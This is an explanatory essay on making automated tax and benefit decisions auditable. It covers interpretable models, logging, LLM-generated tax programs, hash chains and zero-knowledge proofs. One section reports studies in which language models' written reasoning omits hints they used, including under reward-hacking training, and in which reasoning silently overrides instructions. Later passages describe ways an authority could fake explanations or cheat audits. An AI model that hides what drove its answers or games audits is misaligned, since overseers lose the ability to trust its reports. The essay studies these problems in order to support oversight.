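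Finally, the argument requires readable models to perform about as well as black-box models. The usual objection is that they are less accurate. In the Buenos Aires test, the neural network was right in 66% of cases, an ordinary decision tree in 60% and a logistic regression in 59%. A decision tree derived from the network reached 65%. The test set was small, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. All four models were less accurate than calling every taxpayer honest, which would have been right in 77% of cases but caught no fraud. The test used only seven facts per taxpayer, so it cannot show how readable models would perform on files with thousands of variables or on free text.

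A model's average accuracy can also hide high error rates for some groups. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a simple model often reaches acceptable accuracy by fitting the majority and neglecting minorities and unusual cases. A more complex model might make fewer errors for these people, but the results also depend on the goal developers set in training. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an example with invented data in which a model trained for the best average performance is right for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. When the developers instead minimise the error of the worst-served group, the model is right for 83% of the majority and 82% of the minority.

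Another reply is that being able to read a model does not necessarily help people. Krishna and colleagues cite research in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's mistakes. This finding weakens the claim that officials will supervise a readable model better, but not the claim that an explanation taken from the model itself is faithful.

If an authority runs the network that Górski and colleagues tested and uses the tree derived from it to explain decisions, the path shown to a taxpayer is an approximation and may be wrong for that person. Running the tree instead would make the path the actual computation, and in this test would have lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. For tax and benefits data that are already in tables, it seems reasonable to expect an authority to try a readable model first, and to publish the difference in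 accuracy if it prefers a black box.

### Scores that add up

With an additive score, the program gives each fact a number of points and adds them up, so nobody has to estimate afterwards how much each fact contributed. Suppose late filing adds 5 points, being a cash business adds 4, and the authority checks every return with at least 8 points. A restaurant that files late and is a cash business scores 9, so the authority checks its return. The authority can state in its notice that 5 points came from late filing and 4 from being a cash business. These figures are exact, and they stay the same if more businesses start to file late.

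SHAP is also exact for such a score when the facts are independent, but it measures each fact's share relative to the group's average. Lundberg and Lee calculate that share by multiplying the fact's weight by the difference between the person's value and the average. In the group where 10% file late and 80% are cash businesses, the restaurant gets 4.5 points for lateness and 0.8 for being a cash business. These add up to the 5.3 points by which its score exceeds the group's average of 3.7. The plain points are better for a notice because the owner can check them against a published table without knowing anything about other businesses.

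Explaining the decision requires the threshold as well as the points. The restaurant needed both facts to reach the threshold of 8 points, so the score had the same effect as the rule "late and a cash business". If a notice gave the points without the threshold, the owner couldn't work out that filing on time would have been enough to avoid the check.

Logistic regression also adds up its inputs, but in log-odds, a unit that few people know. In the Buenos Aires version, a mismatch between labour costs and net sales has a coefficient of 0.63, which multiplies the odds of fraud by 1.88. A taxpayer with a 50% probability of fraud would move to about 65%. The paper's table mislabels the increase in odds as an 88% change in probability, and a notice could easily repeat the mistake.

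The coefficients also include an odd value of −0.84 for deducting too much, which cuts the odds of fraud by more than half. Noisy data may be the cause, since it is hard to see why an improper deduction should count in a taxpayer's favour. An official who reads the table can ask about this before the authority uses the model. A similar oddity in the neural network was noticed only because a program happened to find the right counterfactual.

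### Laws that require criteria set in advance

Some legal systems avoid the problem by requiring people to set the criteria in advance. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the directive under which national units screen airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The directive lets the units compare the data with "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this word rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of such technology could make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, which might deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

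The court's first reason does not clearly cover a model that an agency trains once and then leaves with its weights unchanged. The court's concern about remedies does apply to a black-box model of this kind, because its weights are still unreadable. The ruling interprets the passenger-data directive and does not directly govern how tax authorities select returns, but a taxpayer challenging an opaque selection model could use the court's reasoning about remedies.

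Finland has a stricter rule for administrative decisions. Since May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to decide cases automatically only by using processing rules that people have drawn up in advance from the applicable law. If a case requires individual judgement, an official must first assess that part of it. A frozen neural network does not qualify, because its weights come from past cases and were not drawn up by people from a statute. An authority could still use a learned model to look for patterns in old files. Before using such a pattern to decide new cases automatically, the authority would need an official to write it down as a rule and find a legal basis for it. The log would then record a rule that the program actually applied.

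## Language models that write out their reasoning

Unlike the fraud network from Buenos Aires, which produced only a probability, a language model can write out steps before it gives an answer. Given the home seller's facts, it might list her 700 days of residence, compare them with the 730 the law requires and state that she gets no exclusion. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It reads much like the trace of a Catala program, but the model produces it very differently.

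Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the program runs the network on the text so far, calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. Each written step is therefore an input to the steps that follow, and a model that has written down the result of a subtraction can use it several lines later. This means the text can help to produce the answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the answer. But the network also performs many calculations for each token that are not written out, and through these a fact can change the answer without appearing in the text.

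*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Levy and colleagues, who describe a model's written reasoning as an "externalized computational state", closer to working notes than to a report for a reader. It also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep generating steps long after the answer is settled. An authority that stores this text has an accurate record of what the model wrote, but only experiments can show whether it also records why the model gave its answer.

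### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to another option, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. If the model switches to C, the hint very likely caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. The model's faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers where the reasoning mentions the hint.

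In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known results on how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that the model has used. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their figures as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking chain of thought is no sign that the explanation is honest. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they used hints more often, but their written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

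Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The text acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with the other ten in between. The developer and the training method predicted the rate better than the model's size did. An authority would therefore have to test the model it uses and retest after each update. None of the 12 is newer than early 2026, so the rates may not hold for later models such as GPT-6.

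Young also found that when the hint was a user's opinion, the text failed to acknowledge it almost half the time. The nearest equivalent in a tax office would be a colleague's note in the file that the taxpayer "looks dishonest". Reasoning models produce a long working text and a shorter answer for the user. In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers, so an agency that stored only the answers would lose most of the acknowledgements.

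All these percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young tried three methods on the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in the form of an opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

There is also evidence that the written reasoning can be faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention planted cues significantly more often than ordinary models do. Other researchers have found that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines this by inserting an error into the written steps and checking whether the rest of the text follows it. A model probably doesn't need written steps to decide whether a letter proves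 an address, so the text may be least reliable for the routine judgements a tax office makes every day.

The written reasoning is still worth keeping, because an official who finds a claimant's nationality in it has good reason to investigate. A missing mention is much weaker evidence that nationality played no part, since even the best model Young tested left out the hint in a tenth of cases. The test also covered only influences that the researchers planted.

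*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied the same problem in cases where models' answers departed from a document they were supposed to follow. With GPT-4o, the most common pattern was a "silent override", in which the chain of thought discussed the document's structure but never disclosed the departure. Claude's text more often assessed whether the content was safe instead of doing the task. This looks responsible, and a reader would notice the substitution only by comparing the text with the original instruction. A log of a language model's work therefore has to include the instructions it received.

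### Why two runs can give different answers

A language model often gives different outputs for the same inputs, for three reasons.

The first is deliberate. If a model gives the word "resolved" a probability of 60% and "unresolved" 40%, the program normally picks one at random with those probabilities. Every later token depends on that choice, so two runs can reach opposite conclusions. Operators can switch this off, as Young did, by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the program always take the most probable token. Young also fixed the seed, the starting value for the random numbers.

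Even then, rounding can change the result, as it can for French income tax. When numbers are rounded, the order in which they are added can change the sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The chips that run language models add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on how many other requests they are processing. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first.

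The third reason is that suppliers replace models, or change the hidden instructions that accompany every request, while the product keeps its name.

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) asked models to calculate the tax in 100 invented American cases, with the relevant law in the prompt, and ran each prompt twice. The two answers differed in 18 cases for GPT-5, 22 for DeepSeek-R1, 42 for OpenAI's o3 and 69 for DeepSeek-V3. The models sampled their answers at random, so fixed settings would presumably have reduced these numbers. GPT-5 gave the same amount twice in 82 cases, but nine of those amounts were wrong.

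An agency that hosts its own model can replay a decision, but it has to keep the exact weights, prompt, temperature and seed, and use software that always adds numbers in the same order. Fixing the order usually makes the model slower. An agency that rents a model over the internet can replay decisions only if the supplier keeps old versions available and offers these settings.

An easier measure is to store the model's output and treat it as an input to the later steps. Anyone can then recompute those steps, though not the output itself. For a disputed decision, running the prompt 20 times may be more useful than trying to replay the original run exactly. If the model recommends refusal 12 times and approval eight times, the claimant learns that chance played a large part in her result, which a single log could not show.

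### Letting an ordinary program apply the law

A language model can translate the law into an ordinary program once, before any taxpayer's case arises, instead of making each calculation itself. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, did this with American federal tax forms. The taxpayer fills in some of a form's cells, and official instructions explain how to calculate the rest. The researchers' system creates one function for each cell, and a language model writes the code from those instructions. The system then runs the program on completed sample returns and compares every cell with the correct value. If a cell is wrong, the model rewrites that function and the system tries again. Finally, the researchers freeze the program and test it on separate returns that accountants wrote.

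When GPT-6 filled in returns for 2025 directly, it got 38% of them entirely right, or 66% if it could search the web. The programs it wrote with the repair system got every cell right on all 51 test returns. The repair system explains only part of this gap, because GPT-6's first attempt at a program for 2025 was already right on 95% of returns, and ordinary debugging also raised that to 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with the repair system (85%) than with ordinary debugging (95%). The percentages for 2025 also fit whole numbers of returns only if the models alone were tested on 50 returns and the programs on 40, so the two may not have been tested on the same set of returns.

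The log of such a program can be as detailed as Catala's. One function caps the deduction for state and local taxes at $40,000, minus 30% of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. For a single person with an income of $550,000 who paid $30,000 in these taxes, the trace would show a cap and a deduction of $25,000 each. According to a comment beside the code, the function uses adjusted gross income as an approximation of the *modified* adjusted gross income that the rule refers to. The two can differ, for example for people with untaxed foreign earnings, and the trace alone would not show that the program had used the wrong one.

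A perfect score on 51 returns doesn't rule out further errors, because these returns reached only about 73% of the program's branches, the alternative routes the calculation can take. Han and colleagues also sampled 50 cells from Claude Opus 5.5's version and tried to prove that each function matched the reference program for every possible input. They succeeded for 43. The model's code was wrong in six of the others, and the reference program was wrong in the last, where it gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a test score, but it needs a correct reference program.

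The functions are based on form instructions, which carry less legal authority than the statute. A pointer from each cell to its instruction would help a taxpayer follow the calculation, but would not by itself meet the legal standard of completeness. Replay is easier because the frozen program gives the same result every time. The randomness of the model that wrote it no longer matters as long as the authority keeps the code.

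For each case, Jurayj and colleagues have the language model translate both the law and the person's circumstances into a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, which a separate engine then runs. If the program fails to run within ten seconds, the system gives no answer. With o3, this raised correct answers from 56 to 75 out of 100 and cut wrong ones from 44 to 15. With GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 24 to 13, but correct ones also fell, from 76 to 53, because the system gave no answer in 34 cases. This may be a good trade for a tax office that can pass unanswered cases to an official. In another version, people had already translated the law correctly, and the model only had to translate the facts, with similar solved cases as examples. Combined with checks that made the system decline doubtful cases, this version brought the expected cost of errors and unanswered cases below a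 fifth of the $270 that an average American spends on filing.

In *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each provision into code that states when the provision applies, what counts as compliance and how it affects other provisions. A verification step scores the code, and the model revises it, normally for up to ten rounds. The code comes with a checklist of factual questions. For each new case, the model answers the questions from the case text, and the code applies the provision to the answers.

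Kim and colleagues' main example is a Korean agency that passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. A language model alone classified this as lawful because the agency had disclosed the outsourcing. The checklist included whether it had done so in June 2020, and the program found a violation. On two European laws and a Korean one, the system beat its competitors by 3.1 to 12.3 points on F1, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms. On American tax law, it was only 1.4 percentage points more accurate. Kim and colleagues mention earlier work that translated tax statutes into Catala, but they think such translations are limited in how well they capture complex law and tend to contain invented content.

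### How the facts get into the program

All three systems produce a real trace of the calculation, but they differ in where that trace begins.

| System | What the language model does | What the program's trace covers | What the trace omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Writes the code for every cell in advance | Every cell, from the figures entered to the tax due | Where the figures came from |
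| Jurayj and colleagues | Codes the law and the facts for each case, or only the facts | The coded facts and the rules applied to them | Why a sentence in the case became a particular fact |
| Kim and colleagues | Codes the law in advance, then answers the checklist for each case | The answers and the conditions they met or failed | Why the model answered yes or no |

Suppose a home seller sends in an electricity contract that starts on 1 March and a letter explaining that she moved in on 1 May. A language model takes 1 March as the start of her residence. Every later step is correct, but because the program starts from the wrong date, it counts 61 days too many. If she lived in the home for 700 days, she passes the test with 761.

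This kind of mistake is fairly simple to remedy. The log should link each fact to its source page and passage and include the text the model extracted. An official who follows the link finds an electricity contract and can ask whether it proves residence. The authority could also require an official to confirm the few facts that decide the case.

Links help much less when the model leaves something out. If it never extracted the date in the seller's letter, the log has no entry for anyone to check. The researchers' tests give little indication of how often this happens, because Han and colleagues started from figures already in the right boxes, and Jurayj and colleagues used short invented cases and sections of law edited to remove ambiguity. A real taxpayer's reply may contain a handwritten letter, photographs of receipts and a bank statement with two pages missing.

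### The US tax agency's pilot

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is now testing an agent on replies of this kind. Jim Clifford, director of return integrity and compliance services in its Taxpayer Service Division, described the pilot at a conference on 13 November 2026, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. Machine-learning models already flag unusual returns, which the agency compares with other data to look for identity theft or fraud. Clifford wants the agent to then read the taxpayer's response, "summarize it, build a case, and hand it off to an employee" who makes the decision. He gave no date for deployment.

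The AI agent would neither select the return nor decide the outcome, but the employee may see the taxpayer's defence only through the agent's summary. Kerry Thornhill gives a hypothetical example in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026). The IRS is holding a woman's return for an identity check. She replies that she has moved, and encloses a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent summarises these as "address documents provided". The employee keeps the hold, and the notice states that her response did not resolve the concern. She cannot tell whether the employee ever saw the employer's letter.

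Thornhill notes that the report leaves open whether employees receive the original pages, whether the agency keeps the summaries and how it would detect omissions. Clifford also cited a 99% accuracy rate, but that rate was for stopping attempted refund fraud through identity theft, so it does not measure the quality of the summaries.

To discover an omission afterwards, somebody has to compare what the taxpayer sent with what the employee saw. The agency would need to keep:

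- every page of the reply as it arrived, with a page count and the date of receipt;
- the text that software extracted from each page, since a blurred scan can produce a blank;
- the instructions to the agent, the version of the model and its settings, and a list of the pages it received, because a long reply may have been cut short;
- each draft of the summary, with a link from every sentence to the page behind it;
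- the agent's other actions, such as searching a database or discarding a duplicate;
- what appeared on the employee's screen, and which original pages the employee opened;
- the decision, the reasons for it and any changes the employee made to the summary.

The links are more useful here than they were for a single fact, because a program can use them to list the pages that no sentence refers to. In Thornhill's example, the employer's letter might be on that list, and the employee could read it before deciding. A vague phrase such as "address documents provided" could still link to all three documents but leave out what they contain, so the agency would also have to check samples by hand. It could give some full replies to a second employee who had not seen the summary, and compare the two employees' decisions.

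It could also adapt the hint test by having the agent summarise the reply again without the employer's letter. If the summary stays the same, the letter had no visible effect. Because two runs can differ anyway, this takes several runs with the letter and several without. The agent's chain of thought would be a poor substitute for such checks, since GPT-4o's could include a long discussion of a document without any mention that the answer departed from it.

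The IRS's inspector general examined five of the agency's AI uses and found that four had no documentation of testing, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Managers said they had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks. The agency has since accepted the inspector general's recommendations and says it has acted on those about data quality.

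The pilot is also unlikely to be the only AI that handles a taxpayer's letter. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* counted 61 AI uses at the agency in January 2026, up from 49 a year earlier. One planned agentic tool would decide where to send scanned mail. If it sent the second half of a reply to the wrong department, the case-building agent could summarise everything it received and still produce an incomplete file, so the log would have to start with how the mail was routed.

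### India's instruction to tax officers

India has addressed the employee's side of the problem. On 26 October 2026, its Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs issued a set of circulars on the goods and services tax. One requires human oversight when officers use AI in adjudication, the process in which an officer hears a disputed tax demand and issues an order. Information from AI tools must be "independently verified for accuracy before reliance or incorporation into the adjudication order", as Mint's *CBIC circulars* quotes it.

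This permits AI but makes the officer responsible for what it produces. Checking for accuracy works best on errors that appear in the output, such as a wrong date or an invented court ruling, but an officer could check every sentence of a summary and still not notice that it omitted a letter. Press reports of the circular mention no duty to record which tool the officer used or how the officer checked its output, so an auditor might have trouble finding out whether anyone had checked it.

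Another instruction in the circulars may do more to expose omissions, although it does not mention AI. Business Standard's *GST officers told to split multi-yr tax notices, substantiate fraud claims* reports that orders must address the points the taxpayer raised and explain why the officer accepted or rejected them, and that the phrase "reply has been considered" is not enough. If a taxpayer relied on an employer's letter and the order does not address it, she can see the omission without access to the log, whether the officer or a language model overlooked the letter. The notice in Thornhill's example would not meet this requirement.

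Officers may also use AI without telling anyone. The New Indian Express' *Lack of clarity on AI usage causes confusion* reports that tax officials in the Indian state of Telangana have been using it unofficially to draft notices and orders and to summarise case records. A state circular of 18 August banned them from entering any taxpayer data into outside AI platforms and threatened disciplinary action and prosecution. It still allows abstract legal research and help with the wording of drafts. The ban protects confidential data, but it also gives an officer who breaks it a strong reason not to record the AI use in the case file. The log would then name the officer as the author of a summary that a language model wrote.

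## How outsiders can check that a log is true

The agency that makes a decision also writes its log, so an entry as misleading as the Telangana officer's can look normal. Outsiders need more than one check to find out whether an entry was accurate when the agency made it, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether the agency has handed over everything.

### Running the program again

The most basic check is to rerun the published program on the logged inputs. The benefit claimant whose log lists an income of 1,400 euros can confirm her payment of 440 euros by hand. A French taxpayer would need software such as Mlang, which its developers validated against the tax authority's results.

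A match proves that the result follows from the logged inputs under the published rules, but not that the agency ran those rules. This hardly matters in an assessment, where the amount is correct whichever program produced it, but it matters a good deal when an agency selects people. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that someone picked for an audit can still wonder whether the rule or an official's whim was the reason. A match can't settle this, because the published rule may well cover a person whom the official had other reasons to pursue.

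For a replay to work, the log also has to include everything else that affected the run, including the time on the computer's clock. The US State Department's diversity visa lottery awards 50,000 residence permits a year. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system without recording them, so a second run would have produced different winners.

The published program may not be the one in use. In the United States, an independent commission tests voting software before polling places may use it. Yet Kroll and colleagues report that many jurisdictions have run newer, uncertified versions because of pressure to add features or fix bugs.

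People who recompute their own cases will find errors that hurt them, but those who received too much have little reason to complain. To find favouritism, an auditor has to recompute many people's decisions. Recomputing also cannot expose an alteration that keeps the arithmetic consistent. Suppose a claimant reported 900 euros and was entitled to the full 600. If somebody later changes the logged income to 1,400 and the payment to 440, the recomputed payment will still match the log.

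### Chaining the records together

An agency can make later changes to its log detectable by calculating a number, called a hash, from the whole content of each record. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before it, so a change to any record affects all the hashes that follow. This lets outsiders check that the agency has kept the log append-only, meaning that it has added records but not changed or removed old ones.

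A toy version of the check computes each record's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the amount in the new record and keeping the last three digits. The first record has no predecessor, so its calculation starts from zero.

| Record | Amount | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The program sets the payment | 440 | 0 × 7 + 440 = 440 | 440 |
| 2. An official lowers it | 300 | 440 × 7 + 300 = 3,380 | 380 |
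| 3. The program recalculates it under a new law | 520 | 380 × 7 + 520 = 3,180 | 180 |

Suppose the agency deletes the second record to hide the official's decision. The third record now follows the first, and its fingerprint should be 440 × 7 + 520 = 3,600, which is shortened to 600. The stored fingerprint is 180, so anyone who repeats the calculation will see that something is missing.

The agency could replace 180 with 600 or cut off the last record, and the resulting chain would look perfect. Outsiders could detect either change only by comparing the chain with a copy of the original fingerprint that the agency can't change. To provide such a copy, the agency could print the latest fingerprint on every notice it sends, or publish one each day in an official gazette.

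The toy rule is also easy to cheat. If the agency deleted the second record and changed the amount in the third to 100, the last fingerprint would still be 180. Real hash functions prevent this. SHA-256, a common one, produces a number of up to 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different records that produce the same number.

A record that was false when the agency wrote it passes all these tests. If an official enters "no payslip received" while the payslip is in a tray, the chain preserves the false entry. A record that nobody wrote, such as one of the risk score that prompted a check, leaves no gap in the chain. Only a comparison with something outside the log can reveal such errors. The claimant might have a postal receipt, or the scoring program might keep its own count of the files it scored.

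Chains also conflict with the duty to delete personal data. Agencies can avoid this by storing the records elsewhere and putting only their fingerprints in the chain, so that the content can be deleted but the deletion remains visible. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes a scheme built on a blockchain, a chain of records that many computers maintain jointly. The scheme prevents back-dating and makes the agency accountable for deletions. But a plain fingerprint is not enough to protect privacy, because if a record contains only a monthly income, a neighbour could calculate the fingerprint of every income up to 10,000 euros and see which one matches.

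### Sealing the rules in advance

A cryptographic commitment removes that weakness. In the simplest form, the agency mixes a long random number into the record before calculating the fingerprint. It then publishes the result and keeps the random number as an opening key. Kroll and colleagues compare this to a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the contents from outside, and the agency can't swap them later, because no other document will fit the published commitment. A commitment to a whole program is typically only 128 or 256 bytes long.

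This is useful for tax selection, where authorities have a real reason for secrecy. Evaders who knew which entries trigger an audit would change those entries. But a secret rule is also easy to abuse. A corrupt authority could choose its target first, guess what is in the target's return and then write a rule to catch it. Kroll and colleagues propose a procedure that keeps the rule secret and still rules this out. Applied to a tax office, it would run as follows:

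1. Well before the filing season, the office fixes its selection program and publishes a dated commitment to it, A.
2. When a return arrives, the office publishes a commitment to the data in it, B.
3. The office runs the program and publishes a commitment to the outcome, C.
4. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the program in A, applied to the data in B, gives the outcome in C.
5. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the program, the return or the outcome. If every taxpayer's proof refers to the same A, the office used the same rules for all of them.
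6. If a taxpayer goes to court, the judge can order the office to open the commitments and compare the contents with what it published.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Many such proofs turn a calculation into a claim that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a false claim will almost certainly fail when a program checks it at a point picked at random from an enormous range. An additional masking step keeps the values hidden. The same technique can prove properties of the rule. For example, it can show that a person's score would have been the same if the program had been given the opposite gender.

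Without the fourth step, the office could publish a meaningless number in place of a commitment. A court would discover this when it asked for the contents, and could assume the worst about them, but it would never learn what rule the office had used. The proof prevents this substitution because the office can produce one only if it has contents that match the commitment. The office could still destroy the opening key afterwards.

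Kroll and colleagues propose that the State Department commit to its visa lottery software in advance and to the data in every application. The lottery's random numbers would come from a seed that no single party controls. The department could make this seed by combining a secret number it had committed to earlier, numbers drawn at a public ceremony, and an identifier from each application. Anyone could then confirm that the committed software selected the announced winners from the committed entries. This would also help winners who risk reprisals at home because people suspect that the US government rewarded them for secret cooperation.

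The weak point is the list of entries. The department could add invented applicants and give their places to people it favoured, and proving that a list contains no such entries is difficult. A benefits agency could instead leave some decisions out of the list and prove every decision it reports.

A proof of consistency also does not show that the rule is lawful or fair, since an authority could prove that it had applied a discriminatory rule to everyone in the same way. Kroll and colleagues leave it to an oversight body to check that the sealed program implements the statute. Kim's reply to them, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), argues that bias often comes from wider social processes instead of the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes.

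### What such proofs cost for learned models

Checking a proof is quick, but producing one takes far longer than the original calculation, because the program has to redo the model's arithmetic with very large whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one training step for an adapted language model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on a single chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

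The figures below are from their November 2026 survey. The systems ran on different hardware and with different security settings, so the rows show orders of magnitude, not a ranking.

| What the proof covers | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | just under 15 minutes |
| A whole generated text | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 174 tokens a minute |
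| A whole generated text | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens a minute |
| One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| Generated text | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second |

The last figure comes from a company, Attestable, and is far faster than the rest. At that rate, a proof for a 500-token summary of a taxpayer's letter would take about ten seconds. *Beyond Training* (2026), published two months before the survey, rated proofs for the largest models as still needing research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them.

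Faster methods check less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a full proof of one run of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Its own method commits to all the intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network, so a single check could miss an error elsewhere. Running the model on secure hardware is also fast but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

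Tax and benefits authorities mostly need proofs for much smaller models. The fraud network from Buenos Aires, for example, has about 900 weights. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) tested small neural networks and random forests on an ordinary server. Proving a prediction and its LIME explanation took at most a minute and a half, and checking the proof took 0.12 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a risk score that starts a tax audit lasting weeks.

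The systems that Xia and colleagues measured first convert a model's weights to whole numbers or fixed-point decimals, which changes its outputs slightly. The authority has to use the converted model for its real decisions too, because otherwise its proofs will apply to a different model from the one it uses.

An official auditor with access to the model can rerun it and doesn't need the proofs. These are for taxpayers and the public, who may not see the model.

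### One explanation cannot be checked

A taxpayer who receives an explanation without a proof can't tell whether it is the real reason for the decision. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) illustrates this with a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. Since this is illegal, he hides it by inventing a reason that the person will accept.

Suppose a tax office flags late returns from foreign owners, but tells one of them that it flagged her because she filed late and runs a cash business. She can confirm that both facts are true and that the result fits the stated reason. But the explanation claims that the office would flag anyone else for the same reason, and she cannot check that.

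Le Merrer and Trédan prove that the office can always find such a cover story. Every possible rule that ignores nationality has an opposite, and only one of the two flags her, so exactly half of these rules give the result she received. The office only has to pick a plausible one from that half and present it as the real rule. They also show how to do this with a decision tree, by removing each question about a forbidden fact and keeping the branch the person would have followed.

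People can detect the lie by comparing their cases. If a second owner also filed late and runs a cash business but was not flagged, the reason given to the first owner cannot be the whole truth. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they match on every permitted fact but get different results. Such a pair exists somewhere exactly when the rule depends on a forbidden fact.

Finding an incoherent pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers, then replaced one customer's employment, age, foreigner status, and sex and marital status (a single attribute) with another's. Changing all four attributes altered the credit rating in 4.25% of cases, and changing only sex and marital status altered it in 0.27%. They estimated that, if the model discriminated, someone would need to test 160 pairs in the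 first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent pair. If each pair has a probability p of exposing the model, the chance that n pairs all fail to expose it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 1% after 107 and 1,704 pairs, so their estimates are cautious.

Taxpayers can't run this test themselves, since it would mean filing hundreds of invented returns. They would have to pool real decisions through an adviser or an association. Even then, people who were not flagged usually receive no notice, so the other half of each pair exists only in the authority's logs. A notice is also easier to check when it states a complete rule, such as "Everyone who files late and runs a cash business is checked", because a single counterexample can refute it. Almost any set of decisions would be compatible with a vaguer notice such as "Late filing was among the main factors".

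### Audits that the audited party can prepare for

Volkswagen designed the engine software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. An authority or its supplier could cheat an algorithm audit in the same way. Yadav and colleagues list several ways to do this: using one model for decisions and another for explanations, switching models for particular people, and changing the model after the auditors have left.

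A commitment blocks these switches if it covers real decisions as well as the audit. The auditor could print the model's commitment in the audit report, and the authority could print it on every notice. A taxpayer whose notice had a different commitment would know that the audit didn't cover the model used in her case.

A dishonest authority could also manipulate the settings of an explanation method. LIME, for example, relies on randomly altered copies of a case, so the authority could try many sets of copies until one gave a harmless explanation. In *ExpProof*, the model's owner commits to a secret random number, the customer then sends another, and the program generates the copies from the sum, so neither side can steer the result. The proof confirms that the owner ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but a model built to make LIME give misleading explanations would still pass.

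Auditors can also keep their test cases secret until the developer has committed to a fixed model. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a language model's weights once, at release, and can reuse that commitment in later audits. Xia and colleagues describe the resulting proof as showing how well the committed model performs on inputs the auditor chose.

The same principle works for ordinary logs without cryptography. If 1% of an agency's records are false, a random sample of 459 has a 99% chance of including at least one false record. The auditor has to draw the sample after the agency can no longer change the log, and then compare it with papers the claimants kept. Comparing it only with the agency's own files would mostly confirm that the agency's records agree with each other.

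### The Post Office's Horizon records

In 1999 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, had to pay for shortfalls in their accounts. About 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted over the following 16 years, according to the public inquiry's figures in The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*.

Horizon processed branch transaction records in central data centres. If a bug wrote a wrong record, adding up the records again would have produced the same shortfall, and a hash chain would only have preserved the mistake.

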